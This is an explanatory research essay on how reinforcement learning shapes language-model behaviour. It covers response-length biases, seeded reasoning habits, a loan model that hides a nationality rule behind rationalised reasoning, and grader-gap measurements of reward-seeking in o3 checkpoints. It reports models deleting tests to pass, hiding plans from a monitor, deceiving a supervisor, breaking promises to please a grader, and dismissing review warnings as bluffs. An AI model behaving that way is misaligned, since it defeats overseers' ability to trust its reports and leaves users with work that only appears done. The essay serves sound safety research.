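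Answers can grow too long even when the training rule doesn't divide by each answer's length. Nohara and colleagues trained the version that produced the 12,000-token answers with a rule that divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, and its answers still grew well past the most accurate length.

### When the same division shortens answers

Dividing by length can also make answers shorter. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and the division gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. *Part I* (2025) reports that the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, dropped the division because it weakened learning from long answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports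 experiments in which DAPO consistently produced longer answers than GRPO. If the division always lengthened answers, we would expect DAPO's to be shorter.

DAPO's alternative, which averages over all the tokens in a group, is also biased. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this rule gives wrong answers more total weight if they are longer than correct ones. Researchers who compare two update rules therefore need to check that the second is free of length effects.

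In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in length caused by the reward from those caused by the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, twice, changing only the loss. Its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

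Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance between correct and wrong answers. They think the division has little effect in GRPO because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to an update. GSPO, with commonly used settings, clips more wrong answers than correct ones, so correct answers dominate the update. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

To test this, they multiplied each answer's loss in GSPO by the answer's length, which cancels the division. Average length on validation problems rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another. Accuracy rose too, by an average of four points across four maths benchmarks for the smaller model. Removing the division lengthened answers here, whereas in Dr. GRPO it had curbed their growth.

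Response length also depended on the training problems. With GSPO unchanged, the vision-language model's answers became shorter when it trained on visual reasoning problems and longer when the researchers added maths problems. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the maths required. This result supports a reward-driven effect, although adding problems changes the prompts as well as which answers earn reward.

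*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) changes the reward but keeps the same web prompts, which makes the comparison cleaner. On AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, answers averaged about 440 tokens after training with a program that checked final answers and 528 after training with a reward model that scored whole answers for quality. The base model's answers averaged 668 tokens, so neither reward made answers longer.

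Settings that seem unrelated to length can affect it just as much. In preliminary runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that answers became shorter when they sampled 512 prompts at a time and made several updates from each batch, but grew longer throughout training when they sampled 64 prompts and made one update per batch. They suspect that repeated updates widened a numerical mismatch between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model.

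These experiments show that the reward and the update rule can each change response length, but not how much either contributed to the increase in R1-Zero's response length. Estimating that would require retraining R1-Zero with a corrected update rule.

### A rise that appears in every run

Several teams reproduced R1-Zero's increase in length, some of them using an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations and found that all five divided by length anyway. The PPO reproductions therefore may not show that the increase occurs without that division.

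A term in shared code can therefore produce a smooth rise in every seed and in independent laboratories, so repeating the run would not reveal that the term is the cause.

A random-reward control could miss it too. The division encourages a model to ramble after a mistake because wrong answers have negative advantages. If a coin flip set the reward, an answer with a mistake would be as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, and the effects on stopping and continuing would cancel out on average. Clipping aside, length would stay roughly flat. The researchers could correctly conclude that there was a signal effect, since the rise depended on information in the reward, but they would be wrong to conclude that longer answers had earned more reward. To test that, they would need to keep the true reward and change the division.

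The same could happen with metagaming. If a model that is stuck on a problem tends to speculate about how its answer will be graded, dividing by length could make this speculation more common in failed attempts, even if it never helped the model earn reward. If so, retraining with a constant divisor would reduce the rise, as long as the new rule did not introduce its own length bias.

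## Experiments that add or remove the behaviour

Researchers can also change the behaviour itself while keeping the reward and the update rule fixed. In a seeding experiment, they teach a model the behaviour before reinforcement learning and see whether the behaviour persists through that training. In a removal experiment, they remove the behaviour from a trained model's outputs and see whether the reward falls.

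### Four habits in a number puzzle

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

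Before training, Qwen already showed four behaviours much more often than Llama did: verification (checking a result against the target), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target).

To test whether these habits explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen combinations of them. They fine-tuned the models on sets of 1,000 such solutions, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

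| What Llama learned before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions with all four habits | At least as high as Qwen's |
| Solutions with all four habits, all of them wrong | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the full solutions | About 30–35% |

Wrong solutions improved Llama just as much as correct ones, so copying correct answers can't explain the improvement. Placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so being able to write at length wasn't enough.

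### Which habits the reward kept

When Gandhi and colleagues primed a model with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. This contrast is more informative than a single rise because the four habits came from the same examples and went through the same updates. An explanation that applies to all of them, such as outputs getting longer overall, can't easily account for two rising while two fell. Outputs with backtracking and verification probably earned more reward.

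The contrast doesn't show that each habit earned reward by itself. When a model's check shows that a result is too high, the model will usually try something else, so verification could have spread because it accompanies backtracking. Every set of habits that Gandhi and colleagues tested included backtracking, so they could not tell whether the other three would persist without it.

Backward chaining and subgoal setting also persisted when backtracking was the only other habit in the examples. The covariance formula may explain this, because an output gains only if it scores above the average of the outputs it competes with. A strategy can therefore decline when the model has a better one and persist when it doesn't. Response length may also matter, since Gandhi and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and a model that tries four strategies is more likely to reach that limit before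 it reaches an answer. Under either explanation, whether the reward favoured or opposed these habits depended on what else the model was doing.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a causal factor in self-improvement. Their experiments support that conclusion about what allowed accuracy to rise, but they don't show why the habits became more common. To find that out, they would also need to train the primed model with an uninformative reward. Backtracking lengthens failed attempts, so an implementation of PPO that divides by length could make it more common even if it earned no reward.

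### What else priming changes

A model trained on a thousand solutions by Claude learns their layout, their way of writing arithmetic and their way of finishing, as well as the four habits. The empty and placeholder controls lack these other features. A closer control would be solutions by Claude that go straight to an answer without any of the four habits.

Another experiment by Gandhi and colleagues comes closer to this. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, had a larger model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the habit-rich pages matched Qwen, while the other improved little. The two groups still came from different source pages, and all four habits varied together, so the experiment can't show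 which of them mattered.

OLMo 3 went through something like priming by accident, because some of its SFT answers to safety prompts already verbalised evaluation awareness. Researchers could do this deliberately by fine-tuning two copies of the model on the same answers, with the sentences about tests deleted from one copy's set, and then giving both copies the same RLVR. If verbalised awareness rose only in the copy that had seen those sentences, the rise during RLVR would depend on what the model had learned from SFT. Deleting sentences would also change the training data much less than adding a thousand new solutions does.

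### The same reward from different starting points

Researchers can only guess what most models learned in pretraining, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own, with 150 million or 1 billion weights. The training text combined general mathematics with up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rewarding correct answers.

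In nearly every PPO run, one format took over.

| Model size | Worked solutions in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | A mixture | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
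| 1 billion | All three sets | Ordinary language rarest | Ordinary language |

In most runs, the format that took over had the highest accuracy at the start, as we would expect if the reward selected it. The last two rows are exceptions, because TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start in both. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the switch to that format coincided with a drop in overall accuracy.

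These exceptions don't refute the covariance formula, which predicts only the next update. If the larger model's answers in ordinary language improved faster than its code during training, they could have overtaken it. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. The accuracy figures also pool different problems, so they may not match the reward gap on any one problem. Chance is a less likely explanation for the switch between four and eight copies, because GRPO produced the same two winners as PPO.

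How completely one format replaced the others depended on the training method. A stronger KL penalty left some answers in ordinary language. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct answers, produced only a mild shift towards one format.

Some of the changes can't have affected the reward. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model only on TinyGSM, where functions begin with a copy of the question in quotation marks. The model at first used both single and double marks, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one kind. Both kinds work the same way in Python, so this preference must have spread by correlated selection, optimiser bias or drift.

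Whether a reward for correct answers selects code or ordinary language therefore depends on the model and what it learned earlier. This may also be why the same true reward first increased code reasoning in one Qwen model but eventually reduced it in both that model and another Qwen model.

### A loan officer with a hidden rule

Removal experiments start from a model that has finished training. In the preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers prompted the model to reason step by step and then recommend approval or rejection. They did not tell it that the correct recommendation was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

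The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. Its written reasoning barely reflected the rule. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, mostly in a summary of the application, and nationality never appeared as a reason.

The model justified its recommendation with details in the application other than nationality. Arditi and colleagues gave it two applications that differed only in nationality, both from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. In its reasoning, the model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian but described financial strain and a high risk of default for the American.

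Counting how often the model mentions nationality would therefore have missed the most important change from training. By contrast, in a version where the hidden rule depended on gender, mentions of gender rose from about 75% to 98% of responses, but the model still rarely used gender to justify a recommendation.

### Cutting out the reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the trained loan model would no longer need its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to begin its response with the recommendation.

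| Condition | Recommendations that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, as in training | 99.5% |
| Recommendation forced, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Recommendation forced, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, meaning it no longer has a function, and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The second prompt partly supports the format explanation, since its more natural request recovered almost eight points. But the remaining loss is large. Guessing would be right about half the time, so without reasoning the model kept only 48% of its lead over guessing under the original prompt and 63% under the second. The model can often apply the rule without writing anything first, but the test doesn't show that the reasoning has no function.

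An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model generate a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same. The recommendations mostly depended on the reasoning, even when it contradicted the rule the model had learned.

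The two results are compatible if the model can either take the recommendation from its reasoning or work it out from the nationality. It uses the nationality when the reasoning is missing, but usually follows misleading reasoning when that is present.

A commenter argued that the swap test is too unnatural to reveal much. They suggested that the model chooses a recommendation as soon as it reads the nationality, writes reasoning to justify it, and then copies the verdict from that reasoning because this is easier than searching the prompt again. They added that training had not penalised this shortcut because the reasoning had never contradicted the application before the test, and they expected the reliance on reasoning to fade with longer or more varied training. Arditi agreed that the reasoning works as a reliable cache, but replied that the study was about what models naturally learn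 in this setting, and that the model could have learned to ignore its reasoning but didn't.

Another commenter noted that the reasoning usually ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay. Keeping the reasoning is then almost the same as keeping the answer, so 85% is, if anything, surprisingly low.

Arditi ran two more tests in response. When the model could add to the old reasoning before answering, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model rewrite it, only 37% did. Nationality therefore shapes the reasoning as the model writes it, which supports the idea that the model is rationalising its recommendations. But the model's answer still depends on the reasoning it has written.

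### Reasoning that accompanies reward

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains how useless reasoning could survive training. If a model happens to write a paragraph about stable employment before approving a Canadian, and the approval is rewarded, the update reinforces both, even if the approval didn't depend on the paragraph. The post recommends asking why a given kind of reasoning once correlated with reward, instead of assuming that it helps the model reach its answer.

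This is correlated selection, which requires a lasting association. A paragraph unrelated to the recommendation would appear equally often with right and wrong answers, so only drift could change how common it is.

Rules about income show how a lasting association between reasoning and reward can arise. Before training, a model that discusses an applicant's income will tend to approve people who earn more than they spend. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a surplus, these decisions are right, and reasoning that uses income will coincide with reward. The same reasoning will coincide with no reward if the rule is to approve applicants with a deficit, because the decisions are then wrong.

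Arditi and colleagues checked this across their hidden rules. Before training, they measured the correlation for each rule between using the relevant attribute in the reasoning and giving the correct answer. Training tended to make the model use the attribute more when this correlation was positive and less when it was negative.

The covariance formula predicts this result, and few studies measure such an association before training and then compare it with the change training produces. But the changes were small, and the judge could be misled. After training on the deficit rule, the model called a small surplus dangerously thin for one applicant and a small deficit negligible for another. The judge read each response separately, so it couldn't see the inconsistency and counted both as using income. The correlations also don't show whether the reasoning caused the correct answers or only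 accompanied them.

### Never useful, or no longer useful

Reasoning that serves no purpose at the end of training may never have helped, or it may have helped early on and later become unnecessary. The post calls both cases "vestigial", though the word fits only the second, since a vestigial organ is one that once had a use.

Suppose the maths company finds that double-checking has risen from 10% to 30%, and that blocking the sentence in the final model doesn't lower accuracy. If blocking it also makes no difference at any earlier checkpoint, the sentence probably never helped, and something else raised its rate. If blocking it lowers accuracy by ten points at the start and three points halfway through, the sentence was useful while it spread, and the model later learned to avoid the errors that double-checking used to catch. The final model gives the same result in both cases, so the company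 can tell them apart only by testing earlier checkpoints.

The loan model's reasoning may well have raised the reward at first. Before the model had learned the rule, a favourable paragraph about an applicant probably made approval more likely, which would have raised the reward when the applicant was Canadian. Training would then have selected directly for such paragraphs. The model could later have learned to go straight from nationality to a recommendation. Arditi's tests used only the trained model, so they can't confirm this account.

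Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a similar test before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks, cut its reasoning off at successive points, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 tasks. In 18 tasks it hardly depended on the reasoning at all, which means the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began.

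A decline like this fits the idea that reasoning became unnecessary. But the measure tracks how much reasoning influences the model's answer, so reasoning that changes an answer from right to wrong would also count as important.

Yu and colleagues therefore trained further models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, the models that reasoned finished about five points less accurate on average than those that answered immediately. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points more accurate. Reasoning was evidently not necessary for learning the first group of tasks, but it could still have earned reward early in the runs that used it.

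Before RLVR on eight tasks where reasoning had mattered little, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of clear reasoning with the final answers left out. During RLVR, the model's answers came to depend much more on its reasoning if it had been trained on 64 or more examples, and less if it had been trained on none. Final accuracy was also higher, at 50–63% with the larger sets of examples compared with about 30% without them. The original model may have relied little on reasoning because it rarely wrote any good enough to earn reward.

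*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that in other settings, reasoning peaks and then shrinks as models learn a range of tasks. Similarly, late in training on Countdown, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as that a result was too high, and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A falling rate of written verification could therefore mean that the model no longer needs to write out its checks.

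### Length penalties and harder tasks

Once reasoning stops affecting the answer, outputs with and without it earn the same reward, so the reward does not remove it. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* guessed that such reasoning would mostly vanish if developers strongly penalised length, rewarded only outcomes, and tested the model on inputs like those in training. The commenter thought the post's examples came from unusual inputs or from training that also penalised what the model wrote.

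The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove such reasoning, but warned that it might encourage the model to hide information in fewer words. The author also questioned whether one of the examples, a model trained by Anthropic, had faced unusual inputs.

A larger penalty removes a behaviour faster. Suppose double-checking no longer affects accuracy, and the extra words reduce reward by 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, each update lowers the log-odds of double-checking by 0.001, so reducing its rate from 30% to about 14% takes 1,000 updates. A weak penalty in a short run would therefore leave much of the vestigial reasoning in place.

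The loan experiment had no length penalty, and part of its reward depended on putting the reasoning and recommendation in the required sections. The reward therefore directly favoured having a reasoning section, even if nothing in it mattered. It didn't favour any particular content or length, so the post's question still applies to the paragraphs in that section.

The author thought vestigial reasoning would appear in problems too long to solve in one go, such as a 20-line proof. A model might become able to do five lines' worth of work at once and still write out all 20. Deleting some of the lines would then do no harm, even though deleting the whole proof would ruin the answer. A removal test on a long task should therefore try deleting individual steps as well as all the reasoning at once.

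The choice of replacement text also matters. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial reasoning and found that the gains came mainly from relevant content rather than from length or a general reasoning style. Replacing the removed text with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether accuracy drops because the content is gone or because the format is unfamiliar.

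### Present function and past selection

Whether a behaviour was selected depends on what it did for the model while it was becoming more common, but a removal test measures what it does now. Similarly, blind cave fish can lose the remnants of their eyes without harm, but natural selection still shaped the eyes of their ancestors.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc rationalisation, where a model invents reasons for an answer it has already chosen, from internalised reasoning, where it no longer reasons in the open. Removing the written reasoning could leave the answer unchanged in both cases, so this test may not distinguish them. However, internalised reasoning is more likely to have begun as explicit reasoning that helped.

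Showing that a behaviour is useful does not show that the reward selected it. Code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B accompanied correct answers and may have helped produce them, but it also became more common when a coin flip set the reward. Blocking the code in that run might well have lowered accuracy, even though the reward could not have selected code reasoning.

Stories about how a behaviour arose are also easy to invent after the fact. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI model that learned to pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised mentions of this plan, the model wrote long attempts at an honest solution before deleting the tests anyway. The post suggests that these attempts were useful early in training and persisted after they stopped being useful. A commenter asked why they had persisted in this run but not in the one without a monitor. The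 author suggested that the model might need some obvious plan to start from, but conceded that the two runs might have differed by chance. The author proposed looking at how the reasoning changed during training, which requires checkpoints from before the behaviour spread.

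## Experiments that change what a checkpoint believes is rewarded

Even if researchers show that the reward made a behaviour more common, they may not know why the model behaves that way. A coding model that reliably passes its tests may be trying to give users working code, following habits that happen to pass tests, or working out what the grader checks and aiming to satisfy it. As long as the tests check what users want, the code and the reward are the same in each case. Differences appear only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or when the model thinks nobody is grading.

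### Dispositions that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict which motivations training will leave in a model. It is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and it starts with a "cognitive pattern", some part of the model's thinking that influences its actions. The actions have consequences, such as code that passes its tests, and these lead to reward. The reward strengthens the pattern, which continues to influence the model when people use it. The patterns most likely to last are those that lead to the actions that best preserve them.

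Models can earn reward equally well for very different reasons. A reward-seeker wants reward, or something causally close to it. A schemer pursues reward to get through training so that it can later pursue something else, such as power. A model can also have a patchwork of narrow habits that tend to lead to reward, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering the user. If cheating is rewarded, all of these models will cheat. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and that their risks differ.

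When two dispositions earn the same reward, how common each is after training depends on how common it was before. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model seeks reward in 1% of its outputs, schemes in 0.01% and follows narrow habits in the rest. Reward-seeking and scheming both succeed 10 percentage points more often than the habits. Under the exponential update with a step size of 0.1, after 1,000 updates the model seeks reward in 98.6% of outputs, schemes in 1.0% and follows habits in 0.4%. Training has made scheming about 100 times as common, but reward-seeking is still 100 times as common as scheming. With ordinary gradient training the imbalance would grow, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved for strategies that tie for the highest reward.

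The starting rates depend on pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, and nobody knows how to measure them well. The behavioural selection model therefore can't predict motivations from the reward alone.

One of its authors has since written that it leaves out a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on the model's eventual motivations. He also expects motivations to change after training, through something like cultural evolution, once models communicate and remember more. A disposition could then become common even if no reward favoured it.

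### When reward-seeking would spread

A simple mathematical model of training shows when reward-seeking might replace narrow habits. It divides outputs into those where the AI reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. As in the covariance formula, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as outputs of the first kind earn more reward on average. But training also raises the average reward of both kinds, because the AI gets better at whatever it practises. If reward-seeking is rare at first, the AI mostly practises its habits, and these may come to earn as much reward as reward-seeking before reward-seeking has become common.

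Suppose the model seeks reward in 0.1% of its outputs on one kind of task, and for 100 updates those outputs succeed 20 percentage points more often than its habitual ones, after which both succeed equally often. With a step size of 0.1, each of those 100 updates adds 0.02 to the log-odds of reward-seeking, so its rate only reaches about 0.7%.

Now suppose there are ten kinds of task. Habits learned on one are useless on the others, but an update that favours reward-seeking on one task favours it equally on all ten. Each round of ten updates adds 0.2 to the log-odds of reward-seeking, which reaches 50% after about 35 rounds, long before the habits reach the same level.

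Simulations with more varied tasks follow the same pattern. Reward-seeking takes over once the number of different tasks passes a threshold, which is higher if reward-seeking is rarer at the start. This assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills. The simulations also leave out penalties for long reasoning, which would put a model that reasons about its grader at a disadvantage.

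Nobody has yet checked this model against a real training run. Researchers could test its prediction that reward-seeking grows more in a run with 500 kinds of task than in an equally long run with five, but they would need a way to measure reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This can detect reward-seeking in a model that never mentions a grader. It can also show that a model writes about graders without doing what it believes they reward.

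The researchers change the belief through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos, papers and forum threads that present a false claim as fact, and the researchers train the checkpoint to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model doing it, because the checkpoint might then just imitate that model.

The claims concern trivial choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a loop or the more compact list comprehension. If a checkpoint learns that graders prefer comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be seeking reward. Or it may have inferred from the graders' preference that users like comprehensions too, and be trying to please users.

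Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount, whichever party the documents described.

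The solution was to give the grader an opponent. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint. One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. To average over several choices, the researchers use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

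The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, and also set these three against each other as controls. If later checkpoints became more responsive to documents about any authority, one might expect the gaps between these three to grow as well.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding choices and two opposite sets of documents. They then measured coding style on 14 tests, ten of which also involved a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

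Averaged over the 14 tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps among those three stayed comparatively flat. The growth was clearest on two of the four original tests: short Python tasks and a test where the model has to break a promise to finish its work. Results on the other two were mixed, and on one of them the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%.

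The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise, which matters more than the coding choices. The model can complete a coding task only with a tool that it must first promise a supervisor never to use. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

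| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on which belief it held. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, but the difference in honesty between beliefs also grew on the Log Falsification test.

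Both sets of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The early checkpoint therefore did respond to the documents, but it mattered much less whether the grader or the leadership wanted honesty.

### Models with known dispositions

To validate the grader gap, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose dispositions they partly knew. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the grader gap correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. The researchers attribute this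 to weak training rather than to the measurement, plausibly, since this model was also the least consistent of the three before it was given any documents.

Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned to cheat through RLVR on coding tasks where they could edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and did so more openly, which is mild evidence that the gap reflects a real difference between the models.

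The synthetic documents never mention the cheats that these models learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general interest in what graders want. They also show a training effect in two models from different developers. But neither model has a counterpart trained on the same tasks with tests it could not edit, so the increase could have come from rewarded cheating or from reinforcement learning on coding tasks in general.

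### Better use of the documents

Later checkpoints might have a larger grader gap because they make more use of the documents, rather than because they give more weight to graders. The gaps between other authorities stay flat, which is evidence against this explanation, though weaker evidence than it appears.

Suppose a model acts on the documents in 20% of its outputs. When it does, it sides with the grader over users 80% of the time, and when the choice is between users and leadership, it sides with each equally often. Across all outputs, its grader gap is 12 points and its gap between users and leadership is zero. If it later acts on the documents in 60% of outputs and sides with each party in the same proportions, the grader gap triples to 36 points and the other stays at zero. A control that starts near zero therefore can't be used to detect that a model has become more responsive to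 documents in general.

Højmark and colleagues looked for such a change directly. Every checkpoint could answer direct questions about what the grader preferred, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often while it worked. On the ten dilemma tests, among the fifth of outputs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned these claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

The late checkpoint also made fewer mistakes about who preferred what. On one test, the share of mentions that matched the documents rose from 63% to 94%. When a model confuses the two authorities, it follows the wrong preference, and that output cancels out one that follows the right preference. If 37% of outputs are confused, the gap is 26% of its full size, and if 6% are, it is 88%. Better memory could therefore more than triple the gap on that test, at least among outputs that mention the documents.

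To deal with both problems, the researchers recalculated the gap using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The estimated probability that the average grader gap still grew was at least 99.7% against each opponent. This is the best evidence that the late checkpoint was more inclined to act on what it remembered. However, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs qualified on each of the ten dilemma tests. Those few may be unusual, since something made the model think about its grader when it normally didn't.

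At every checkpoint, the model's reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and it hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted. In many outputs, then, the model may have recalled only one preference and followed it, which brings back the ambiguity that the opponent was meant to remove. The coding results therefore support the claim that the model thought of graders more and was more influenced by them. They give less support to the stronger claim that it knowingly chose the grader over its developers. The honesty test is better evidence for that claim.

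### The same conflict stated in a prompt

It takes much less work to tell a model in its prompt that the grader wants one style and the user or leadership wants another. Højmark and colleagues tried this on the early and late o3 checkpoints. Both favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint didn't consistently do so by a wider margin. When the conflict appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more strongly. When it appeared in the user's message, the grader's margin over users rose from 56 to 69 points between the early and late checkpoints, while its margin over leadership fell from 50 to 48.

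The researchers conclude that the prompt method fails, probably because the late checkpoint metagames more and may identify a stated conflict as a test. In one transcript, it used single quotes after writing that the grader preferred double quotes and that the test might be about loyalty to OpenAI. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps.

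These explanations are reasonable but partly circular, because they count the prompt method's failure to show the expected increase in reward-seeking as evidence against the method, when the question is whether reward-seeking increased. The researchers acknowledge that the signals they could observe in the prompt experiments fit either view. Clear cases of the late checkpoint spotting the test and then defying the grader were rare. Until someone better explains the disagreement between the two methods, it should lower confidence in the rise that the fine-tuning method found.

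*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler prompt that did show an increase. The prompt tells the model which number to output, but also contains a stray field hinting that a different number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It ignored the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just responding to any odd detail in the prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it did, and in some of these cases it decided the warning was a bluff.

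That still doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious trap, because falling for it reveals misalignment. The reply was that a schemer might see little risk, since developers rarely retrain a model heavily over minor misbehaviour. The checkpoint also had no safety training to teach it that such behaviour had bad consequences. The grader gap doesn't distinguish these motives either, because under oversight both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards.

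### What the rise says about the reward

The grader gap measures a disposition better than a word count does, but its growth in o3 is also a rise across checkpoints of a single run, which Højmark and colleagues list as a limitation. The high probabilities they report account for random variation in the copies' outputs, but not in the fine-tuning or the original reinforcement learning.

Variation between fine-tuning runs is probably the smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is likely to be larger. But it would have to be very large to explain an increase from 16 to 78 points in the honesty test. We don't know how much the grader gap would vary if OpenAI trained o3 again.

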